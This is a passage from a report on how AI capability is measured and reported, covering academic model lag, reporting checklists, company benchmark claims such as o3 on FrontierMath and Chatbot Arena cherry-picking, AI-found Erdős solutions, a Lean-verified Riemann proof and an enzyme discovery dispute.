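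The reported restrictions at DeepMind and Meta also came well after the decline began, around 2021, so they cannot have started it. The latest of the three datasets ends in 2024, too early to show the effects of the rules reported in 2025.

An embargo would barely show up even in up-to-date counts. Suppose a company posts ten papers a month and, starting in January, puts a six-month embargo on two of each month's papers. It posts eight a month until July, when the first delayed papers come out, and ten a month after that. Its yearly total drops from 120 to 108 and then returns to 120, although a fifth of its papers still come out six months late.

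### Measuring the delay

A better measure would be the time from when a company first has a result to when that result first becomes public anywhere, including in a blog post or system card. Companies could record the date when researchers first submit their work for internal review. An auditor could then calculate what share of results became public within six months, a year and two years. For each period, the calculation should exclude results that have not existed that long.

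Together with the share of results that never come out, this delay would separate most of the explanations:

| What changes | Companies' share of conference papers | Delay before a result is public | Results that never become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities publish more | Falls | Same | Same |
| Companies post results on their own sites instead | Falls | Same or shorter | Same |
| Researchers move to companies that avoid conferences | Falls | Same at each company | Same at each company |
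| A company imposes an embargo | Falls briefly | Longer | Same |
| A company blocks papers | Falls | Same for the papers that appear | More |

Outsiders could estimate part of this without a company's records. An experiment cannot predate the newest model it tests, so a paper that tests a competitor's model released last month was not embargoed for six months, unless its authors added that test later. If DeepMind's embargo had a large effect, the newest outside models in its generative AI papers should have become noticeably older at publication after the rule took effect, relative to those in academic papers on similar subjects.

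Another comparison would be with DeepMind's papers on subjects outside the embargo. If their publication slowed just as much, the cause would more likely be general bureaucracy than a policy on strategic research. Papers that DeepMind blocked permanently would be missing from both comparisons, and only the company's own records could show whether any exist.

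## Which models academic papers test

The models tested in a paper can also show how far academic research is behind the products companies already sell. *Frontier Lag*, by Gringras and Salahshoor, is the largest measurement of this gap, and its September 2026 revision changed many figures from the May version. The typical paper tested a model well below the public frontier. The size of the gap is much less certain, because most authors don't say when they ran their tests and many don't say which model they mean by "ChatGPT".

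### Measuring the gap

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 1, 2026, using terms such as "large language model", "ChatGPT" and "Claude". They found 112,303 candidates and kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named language model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. They left out papers that tested only in-house or unreleased models, so the results do not cover the most advanced models that companies have internally. They did not analyze where the authors worked, so some of the papers counted as academic may come from companies.

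Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to record which models each paper tested and what it concluded, based on its title and abstract. They also used it on the full text of the 4,766 papers available in a readable form. They had planned to use a GPT model but switched partly because DeepSeek's cost about 7% as much. They checked its answers against 231 papers they had coded by hand.

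Each paper's gap is the ECI of the best public model on the day of the test minus the ECI of the most capable model in the paper. A paper that tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet (ECI 130) on the day GPT-5 (ECI 150) came out would have a gap of 20 points. For papers that tested several models, using the most capable one gives the smallest gap.

Few papers gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. If the law school in the invented example had left out its test date, they would have counted back from its paper's publication in March 2028 and assumed a test in September 2027, two months after the real one. Any better model released during those two months would have made the gap look wider than it was.

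With these assumptions, the median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers whose main model had an ECI score. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over this period, so the median paper was about ten months of progress behind. If five points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the best public model could handle tasks about four times as long as those the median paper's model could handle. About 17% of papers tested the best model available, and a quarter were at least 16.7 points behind.

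Other reasonable assumptions give very different medians:

| Assumption | Median gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis: tests 180 days before publication, "ChatGPT" means GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.45 |
| Tests on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Tests 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 usable papers that state a test date | 3.52 |
| Leave out every paper that mentions "ChatGPT" without a version | 7.49 |
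| "ChatGPT" means the best OpenAI model available in ChatGPT that day | 2.21 |

A longer assumed delay makes the gap smaller because the frontier was lower at the earlier date. The figure of 14.84 is also roughly the median model's gap when its paper came out, which matters more to a reader than the gap on the day of the test.

The gap is much smaller among papers with stated dates, and there are several possible reasons. Authors careful enough to report a date may also choose better models. The usual delay may be longer than 180 days, in which case the main analysis overstates the gap. The papers with readable full texts also come disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and the gap was unusually small in 2024.

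Gringras and Salahshoor's main analysis probably also errs by treating "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 Turbo in the 1,897 papers where the main model was simply "ChatGPT". The full text named the actual OpenAI model in 189 of these papers, and it was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo in 119 of them and never worse. Assuming the best available model would also be wrong, since 46 of 75 such papers with tests after GPT-4o came out in May 2024 used an older model. Treating later mentions of "ChatGPT" as GPT-4o gives a median gap of 9.01, even though this often assigns a newer model than the one tested.

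The gap was positive under every assumption they tried, and when they replaced the ECI with two other measures of capability. This is strong evidence that academic papers mostly test models below the public frontier. The exact figure of 10.45 is much less certain.

### Whether the gap is growing

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the gap between the models in academic papers and the best models on sale widened by 4.07 points a year, with a 95% interval from 3.75 to 4.45. That is about a third of the best models' yearly improvement, so the models in academic papers were improving about two-thirds as fast.

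However, the gap did not widen steadily. The median was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 in 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 on. In 2023 almost every paper tested either the best model available or one 12.63 points below it, the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 became the most common main model in 2024, when the best available model was still only slightly better. Companies then released much better models, and academics were slow to adopt them. GPT-4o was still the most common main model in early 2026, nearly two years after its release. A pause in new releases would let academics catch up without changing their habits, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate the 4.07-point trend far into the future.

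The gap also varies by field and by type of publication. The median gap was 3.09 points in scientific reasoning and 12.63 in education. It was 2.91 for arXiv preprints and 12.63 for journal articles. The true difference between preprints and journal articles may be smaller, because Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the same 180-day delay for both. Preprints usually come out faster, so their authors probably ran the tests later than assumed, when the frontier was higher.

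Part of the gap is tier lag, which occurs when a group tests a weaker model, such as GPT-4o mini, although the stronger GPT-4o is available. The rest is temporal lag. Gringras and Salahshoor found a median tier lag of 12.63 points in 4,014 papers, but they counted only papers for which the tested model's family included a higher-scoring model released within 90 days of it. The median therefore had to be positive, and it doesn't measure how common tier lag is.

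The median tier lag is sensitive to a one-day error in GPT-4's release date. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers, the pair of models was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are 90 days apart in the data. The gap is 91 days according to OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4, and correcting it lowers the median tier lag to 8.54 points.

The revised version of *Frontier Lag* no longer divides the gap into peer-review delay and excess delay. Peer review adds to the time between test and publication, but a group may also have tested a model that was already old. Nobody can reliably separate these causes without knowing when the tests were run and why authors chose their models.

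### How old the models are

Some researchers measure the age of a model at publication instead of its distance from the frontier. The law school's model would be five ECI points behind when it was tested and 11 months old when the journal published the result. The two measures can give different results, since a model can be a year old and still be the best available.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 papers and reports that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each had a median age of 281 days. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. One paper came out three days after acceptance, yet its newest model was already about 287 days old. Some preprints also relied on old models. In three posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

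Iacono chose the 40 papers to cover a wide variety of subjects and methods, not at random, so the sample can't show how common old models are. Iacono put the study together in two days with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, but published the details of each paper for readers to check.

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) cover a much larger set of 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. They could calculate the tested model's age for about half of the records. The average age at publication rose from four months in early 2023 to 18 months in spring 2026. If researchers had kept testing the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average would have risen to almost 33 months, so their move to newer models prevented a little over half of that increase.

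The most rigorous studies, randomized trials that assign AI help by chance, tested the oldest models. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that this lag comes from which models researchers choose, not from how long trials take. They point out that 62% of trials tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints, and that trials of families still in development used models no older than those in other studies.

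Their method cannot support this conclusion, because slow trials could produce the whole pattern. They assumed that a study of a model family still in development used the latest version available when the study was published. If both were published in the same quarter, a trial that tested an early version of GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore get the same model age as a quick benchmark test of a later version. They also counted a family as discontinued if it had no new release from 2024 on, so a trial that began with GPT-3.5 in 2023, when it was a sensible choice, would count as using a discontinued model.

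### Negative conclusions

Gringras and Salahshoor found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions test models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, although they had predicted this before their analysis. After they adjusted for field, year and journal, negative papers tested models 0.29 points closer to the frontier, with a 95% interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. At the frontier's average pace, 0.20 points is about six days of progress, so critics do not seem to pick noticeably weaker models.

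This is surprising because weaker models fail more often, so papers with negative results should test somewhat weaker models even if every author is impartial. The difficulty of the task and the authors' standard for success may affect the results much more than how far the model is behind the frontier.

The overall result hides differences between journals and preprints. In journals, negative papers tested models 0.90 points further behind the frontier, as predicted. Among arXiv preprints, they tested models 1.72 points closer to it, perhaps because authors who want to show that a problem persists choose the newest model they can get. Gringras and Salahshoor ran this analysis 14 times on different subsets and definitions without correcting for the number of attempts. If the 14 analyses were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result would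 still be about 51%. The journal result is only just significant and could easily be a chance finding, while the preprint result, in the opposite direction, is much stronger.

The labels are another weakness. A language model classified each conclusion as positive or negative, and its agreement with the hand-coded answers fell slightly below the standard Gringras and Salahshoor had set. Random labeling errors would make a real difference look smaller but would not normally reverse it.

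The result also does not show whether testing old models makes the literature as a whole too pessimistic. Positive and negative papers could test models equally far behind the frontier, and all of them could report lower scores than the newest model would get. A model's distance from the frontier does not measure how wrong a paper is. Finding out which conclusions would change requires repeating the tests with newer models, which Gringras and Salahshoor did not do.

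Studies can also be uninformative because of their design, even if they test the best model. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 clinical studies, of which only 1,048 used real patient data. The rest used simulated cases or exam-style questions. Just 19 were randomized trials that followed patients forward in time. At least a quarter of the studies had samples smaller than 30, and a test of 30 cases has a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points.

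Chen and colleagues also report that models outperformed humans in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons. That figure combines models from almost four years, about two-thirds of them from OpenAI, and compares them with humans at different levels of training. It summarizes those studies' findings reasonably well but is a poor estimate of how often a current model would outperform a doctor.

### Settings and missing details

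Gringras and Salahshoor use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair faults in real software, to illustrate how much a model's settings might lower its score. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the tasks with reasoning at its maximum, averaged over 25 trials. Gringras and Salahshoor multiply this score by nine fractions, each meant to represent one disadvantage of a typical academic test, and get 9.9%. The table shows the score after each of the first four multiplications, calculated from their rounded fractions.

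| Intended disadvantage | Models behind the estimate | Fraction kept | Score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4 | 0.90 | 72.7% |
| Lower model tier | Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.88 | 64.0% |
| Simpler software around the model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.53 | 33.9% |
| No tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 0.69 | 23.4% |
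| Five other disadvantages | Estimates from related tests | 0.42 | 9.9% |

Each of the first four steps also changes the model. The drop labeled "less reasoning", for example, includes whatever Anthropic improved between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and the step for tools compares models from different companies. Only the first three fractions come from direct measurements on this benchmark. Nobody ran the setup that is estimated to score 9.9%. The estimate multiplies all the fractions, which assumes that the disadvantages are independent, although good tools might partly make up for weak reasoning.

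Small losses can add up. Nine disadvantages that each preserve 90% of a score would together leave only 39% of it. But this example doesn't show how much of a real paper's low score comes from its settings, and most papers don't provide enough detail to work that out.

Gringras and Salahshoor looked for those details in the full texts. They also cite Ko, Heo and colleagues' (2025) audit of 159 studies from leading medical journals. Iacono and Bin Tareaf and colleagues checked how precisely authors identified their models.

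| Detail | Share of papers that report it | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 96.9% | Ko and colleagues |
| Version, access date or similar detail in the title or abstract | 67.8% | Bin Tareaf and colleagues |
| Dated version or equally exact identifier | 17.5% | Iacono |
| Test date | 50.9% | Ko and colleagues |
| Test date | 18.4% | Gringras and Salahshoor |
| Reasoning setting, where the model has one | 21.2% | Gringras and Salahshoor |
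| Use of tools, where the model can use them | 5.6% | Gringras and Salahshoor |
| How the authors handled random variation in answers | 15.1% | Ko and colleagues |

The share of papers reporting a model version differs so much between audits partly because the auditors set different standards. Iacono did not accept "GPT-4o" as an exact identifier, since OpenAI has released several versions under that name. Differences between the samples would also help explain why the audits differ in how often papers gave a test date, since leading medical journals probably enforce better reporting than the mix of journals and preprints in *Frontier Lag*. In that larger sample, 28% of medical papers gave a test date, compared with 5% of coding papers.

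Researchers may be unable to repeat a test even when they have the model's exact identifier. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a fairness study of four models. In the second round, the researchers could not test three of them under the same name or through the same route. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) lists 15 models, ten of which were no longer available by August 17, 2026.

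### Claims about AI in general

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (interval 47.3% to 57.9%) make claims about a class of models instead of naming the model tested, so readers can't tell from the abstract which model the result is about.

DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 42% of abstracts as making class-level claims, and Gringras and Salahshoor corrected that figure for the model's mistakes. In the papers coded by hand, it caught about 76% of the abstracts that made such claims and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. If the true share is *p*, then 0.76*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.42, which gives a *p* of about 0.52. Gringras and Salahshoor used a more detailed version of this calculation. The estimate also depends on human judgment, since it is 50.2% using only one coder's labels and 58.6% using only the other's.

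Class-level claims are becoming more common. In the hand-coded sample, their share rose from 42.4% for papers published between 2022 and 2024 to 59.9% for those published in 2025 and 2026. This makes the literature harder to interpret, because models now differ more in price, reasoning and tools than they did when most research groups had two models to choose from.

Some class-level claims are reasonable. A group that tests ten leading models with good settings and sees them all fail in the same way has decent evidence about current language models in general. Gringras and Salahshoor did not separate such papers from those that tested one cheap model. They did count papers that had three problems together: a model at least 12 points behind the frontier, missing or weak settings, and a class-level conclusion without a human comparison. In medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning,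 8.9% of papers had all three. The share rises to 36.8% if either a class-level conclusion or a missing human comparison is enough to count as the third problem.

How quickly a claim goes out of date depends on its subject. Iacono suggests that a ranking of models may need revision after a single release, while a finding about students' trust in AI could last much longer. This seems right, though Iacono has not tested how long different kinds of claims stay accurate. Authors could keep many claims from going out of date by writing in the past tense and naming the model, the settings and the date.

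### Checklists, updates and preprints

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item reporting checklist. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits any of three items: the exact model, whether the claim concerns the frontier or a cheaper class of model, and the reasoning setting, if there is one. Reporting these would take about two sentences.

The checklist includes the test date, but not as one of its three essential items. This is odd, since Gringras and Salahshoor had to guess the date for most of the papers in their own study. But a separate specification for journals treats a missing date as grounds for rejection, and they acknowledge that they have not reconciled the two.

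Checklists work only if journals enforce them. Medicine already has CONSORT-AI, a set of reporting rules for AI trials that covers the system's version. Yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomized trials that named a model family gave a version or similar detail in the title or abstract. Some of the others may have given it in the methods section, which the researchers did not read. Older checklists can also miss problems specific to language models. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a paper on radiology, notes that these models can give different answers to the same question.

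Better reporting would show readers how old a result is without making it newer. Iacono therefore suggests that authors list important new models when a journal accepts their paper and, if the main claim is likely to change, rerun a small part of the test. Only three of the 40 papers had clearly done this. Rerunning 50 of the law school's questions could reveal a rise from 55% to 85%, but not one from 55% to 60%. It would also take little work, because the school has already written the questions and knows the answers.

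Bin Tareaf and colleagues recommend designing trials so that researchers can switch to a newer model during the study, but switching leaves fewer patients for evaluating each model. Gringras and Salahshoor also want research funders to pay for API access, but they have not estimated how much this would narrow the gap. They plan to repeat their audit in spring 2028, which should show whether the gap has changed, but not whether the checklist or the funding caused any change.

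Preprints are the easiest way to publish faster, but arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, has tightened its rules in response to a growing number of AI-generated papers. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension. In October, arXiv also limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time.

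The cap should have little effect on most groups that test models, since few finish more than two papers a month. A prolific author might have to ask a colleague to submit a paper or wait a few weeks, which is short compared with peer review. Revisions to a preprint do not count toward the cap, so a group that reruns its test on a new model can still post the update right away.

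## Independent checks of company claims

Outsiders have to take a company's score on trust until someone repeats the test. If companies overstate their models' performance, the repeated tests should usually give lower scores.

Often nobody independently checks a company's claims. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. Twenty-two of the 40 copied some or all of their competitors' scores from other documents, so the models may have been tested under different conditions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a simple remedy, which is to label scores that only the model's developer has reported.

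Testers have little time and tend to check claims that look doubtful, so the claims they check are not typical. Suppose companies overstate 100 of every 1,000 claims, and testers check half of those but only 5% of the accurate ones. They will check 50 overstated claims and 45 accurate ones, so more than half of the checked claims will fail, although companies overstated only a tenth of all claims. The well-known failures are therefore good evidence of how company claims go wrong, but not of how often they do.

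### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

Epoch AI created FrontierMath in 2024 as a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours to solve. That December, OpenAI demonstrated its reasoning model o3, and its research chief, Mark Chen, said that every model then available scored below 2%. With o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings", he said, "we're able to get over 25%", as BusinessGhana reports. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025.

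OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said publicly that the released version was optimized for cost and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a prerelease o3 on a different benchmark, said that all the released versions were smaller than the one it tested. Epoch AI said that OpenAI might also have used better software around the model, more computing power per question, or a different set of problems (180, compared with Epoch AI's 290).

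The difference in problem sets cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers, while 10% on 290 is 29. If the larger set included the smaller one, the released model must have failed some problems that the December version solved.

OpenAI's published results from December also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. Chen's statement was about an internal system with a large computing budget and may well have been accurate, but it was a poor guide to what customers would get four months later, partly because of cost. The best publicly available models were already better than the released o3 suggested. According to Crouse in *OpenAI's o3*, a model from OpenAI's newer o4 series scored between 15% and 19% in the same round of tests.

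OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept that promise, so they have some reason to distrust any OpenAI score on this benchmark. But training on the answers would probably have helped both the December version of o3 and the released one, so it is unlikely to explain the drop.

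In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model could have lost points for correctly solving faulty problems, so both of o3's scores may have been too low.

Scores are now far higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 98% of Tier 4, or all but about one of the 43 hardest problems. This is again the company's own figure on a benchmark it funded, but Epoch AI's broader ratings support the claim that Astra is unusually good at mathematics. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it a record 170 on a version of the ECI that covers only mathematics.

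### Reporting the best of many tries

A company can also inflate a score by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this practice on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. A handful of companies knew they could do this. In the paper's simulation, a company that tested 20 versions raised its highest score by about 50 points. A model with a 50-point lead over another should win about 57% of their comparisons.

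Luck alone can produce a gain. Suppose a company tests *n* equally good variants, whose scores have a true average *μ* and normally distributed random errors with standard deviation *σ*. The expected highest score is *μ* + *cσ*, where *c* depends only on *n*. The table applies this to variants that would each answer 55% of all legal questions correctly. Each variant answers its own random sample of 200 questions, so *σ* is about 3.5 percentage points.

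| Variants tested | *c* | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 55.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 57.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 59.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 60.4% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 61.6% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 62.9% |

Although no variant is better than any other, a company that tests 20 and reports the highest score can expect to report almost 62%. It would get an unbiased figure by reporting the average score or by retesting the top-scoring variant on new questions.

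LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that a company's decision to submit more tests does not mean that others are treated unfairly, and that it made no sense to list scores for models the public could not use. The reply is partly persuasive, because variants do differ in quality and a company has good reason to release the best one. For the best of 20 variants to score 50 points above the average variant, their measured scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points. If half of the variance comes from real differences in quality, the winner will on average be about 25 points better than the average variant, and the other 25 points will be luck. Scoring the winner only on new votes after release would remove the luck. How much private testing distorts the ranking therefore depends on whether the published score includes the votes that the company used to choose the winner.

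New Chatbot Arena votes cannot verify a company's score if the company releases a different model from the one that earned it. In April 2025 Meta acknowledged that it had promoted a Chatbot Arena score for a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one developers could download.

Developers can get a similar advantage from the wording of a prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) used many reasonable instructions to test embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it. Most of the scores developers had reported were above the median score in the study. The paper notes that this need not be deliberate, since a developer may report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

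### Average differences

The best-known discrepancies all favor the company:

| Model | Benchmark | Company's score | Epoch AI's score | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% | Different version, more computing power, perhaps different problems |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | GPQA Diamond | 65% | 55% | Different test settings |
| GPT-5.1 | SWE-bench Verified | 76.3% | 68% | Different software around the model |

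Broader comparisons find much smaller differences. Epoch AI found that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, generally match those from independent runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings, though developers often do not report enough detail to confirm this.

Another comparison matched developers' scores with tests by the firm Artificial Analysis and found that developers overstated their results by roughly 0.2 percentage points on average, which is too little to matter in practice. For example, the developer of MiMo-V2-Flash reported 83.7% on GPQA Diamond, while Artificial Analysis measured 83.5%. But the comparison verified only pairs with the same model, benchmark and method, which would exclude a case like o3, where the main problem was that these differed. Most benchmarks had a score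 from only one source, so they couldn't be checked.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Companies seem to report their results accurately, but they choose favorable conditions, and those conditions matter more on some tests than on others. Multiple-choice tests such as GPQA Diamond leave little room for such choices. Even so, one of OpenAI's open-weight models scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond when Epoch AI varied the prompt and the level of randomness, though chance could explain a spread that size.

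SWE-bench Verified leaves much more room for the tester's setup to affect scores, because the model has to navigate a codebase with the tools the tester provides. The Decoder reports that changing only the surrounding software moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports an eight-point gap for GPT-5.1, which is within that range, and a smaller gap for GPT-5.2, which scored 74% in Epoch AI's test.

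In such cases the company's score may be a more accurate estimate of the model's best performance than the independent score, because the company knows which tools suit its model. Epoch AI's score is better for comparing models from different companies, since each model gets the same tools. Customers will get a score closer to the company's only if they use similar tools.

Claims to be the best are easier to exaggerate than individual scores. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as state-of-the-art in software engineering, among other fields. Lee's analysis ranked Astra first overall, with an ECI of 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but placed it behind Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167. OpenAI's claim could still be true on the benchmarks it chose to report.

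OpenAI also wrote that Astra could handle "the most demanding professional work". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of Astra's successor and five other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The test reflects one employer's standard, but it suggests that leading benchmark scores can overstate how well a model will do a particular job.

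### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind thousands of questions, many with small cash prizes. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists more than a thousand of them on a website and marks each as open or solved.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, went further, writing that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to The Decoder, GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and "open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. None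 of the ten problems was newly solved, and Weil deleted the post. Finding the papers was still useful, but it was evidence that GPT-5 could search the literature, not that it could prove something new.

Other people soon made the same mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college, announced an AI solution to Problem 333 on Christmas morning. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that its system had gone through 700 problems, solving four and finding old solutions to nine others. The team reported these nine, more than two-thirds of the answers, as rediscoveries.

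But Bloom's correction was soon out of date as evidence that language models could not solve open problems. By January 4, less than three months after Weil's post, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728. Another AI tool checked the logic, and nobody could find an earlier proof. In May, a second DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved nine of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each.

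On May 20 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. This time it published comments from nine leading mathematicians. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close to that." *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) notes that Bloom, who had corrected the October claim, also contributed supporting remarks. OpenAI had chosen these mathematicians, but they put their reputations behind the result, and anyone who disagreed could check the proof.

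Until then, most of the new Erdős solutions had come from hobbyists and students using publicly available models, which surprised Bloom. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they prompted it as if the problem were easier. The public model could do more than OpenAI had announced. There is no sign that OpenAI was hiding this ability, and it may not have known about it. A company can understate a model's abilities because none of its staff have tried the right prompt. OpenAI's staff also underestimated the internal model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

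Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that with AI results in mathematics, "successes are announced and failures are not." Their benchmark avoids this by giving every model the same 68 open problems, a budget of $300 for each, and no human help. A solution counts only if it comes with a proof that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

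That is half the 6% of problems that OpenAI's internal model fully solved in October. The comparison is loose because Bloom chose the 68 problems partly for their difficulty, and two successes in so small a sample are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4% to 10%. AI has done much better on easier research problems. In June 2026, the best model in an independent test called First Proof got six or seven out of ten right, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026).

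### How people checked the Riemann proof

At 17 million lines, Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was too long for anyone to read before judging it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts in number theory had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Alpöge therefore had no opportunity to substitute an easier statement.
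2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools compared the theorem that the code proves with the statement in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. Several independent proof checkers accepted the export. Two of these come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

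A dishonest or careless proof could still assume what it is supposed to prove. Rubinstein therefore searched the source files for hidden assumptions and confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A separately written checker then went through all 1,484,729 declarations the theorems rely on. On the day of the announcement, Sutherland had already reported successful runs of several of the same checks at MIT (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

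These checks are much stronger than peer review, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement is right. OpenAI's October results were weaker in this respect. When Leech and colleagues wrote about them four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal versions of the problems matched the originals. A correct proof of a slightly different problem would have passed the computer's check. The risk was smaller for one of the most important results, a step toward the Riemann hypothesis, because its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition.

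Most of the October results had no complete Lean proof, so people had to find errors by reading. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three preprints less than 24 hours after the release. Nobody could have read all the papers closely by then.

A correct proof also does not show how much of the work the AI did. Alpöge, an expert in number theory, has described guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Confirming every line by computer does not show whether Claude would have found the proof with a less capable partner or alone.

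The hypothesis is proved, but mathematicians are still working out why the proof works. Rubinstein's guide, a draft written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22. It explained the argument in ordinary mathematical language but relied on 13 statements that it did not prove outright.

### The enzyme dispute

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, and a true claim there can still mislead people about what an AI did. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its AI agents had discovered an unusual DNA pattern in viruses. The pattern appeared to belong to an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists use to edit genes. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

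Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by a team there. The team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

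If two groups found the same pattern, it is more likely to be real. The dispute is about whether Claude found it independently. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. That would make the discovery weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone, even if no information leaked from Copenhagen. Both groups may also have searched the same public databases and noticed the same thing, as competing scientists often do.

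The Copenhagen team's publication lag made the dispute harder to settle. A preprint would have given its finding a public date, and Anthropic could then have cited it or excluded it from the search. The team can use dated drafts to show when it made the discovery, but only Anthropic has the records that could show how its agents made theirs. These include the instructions its staff wrote, the agents' logs and the model's training data. An independent biologist with access to all three could probably determine how much of the search was Claude's own work.

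## Repeat tests of published failures

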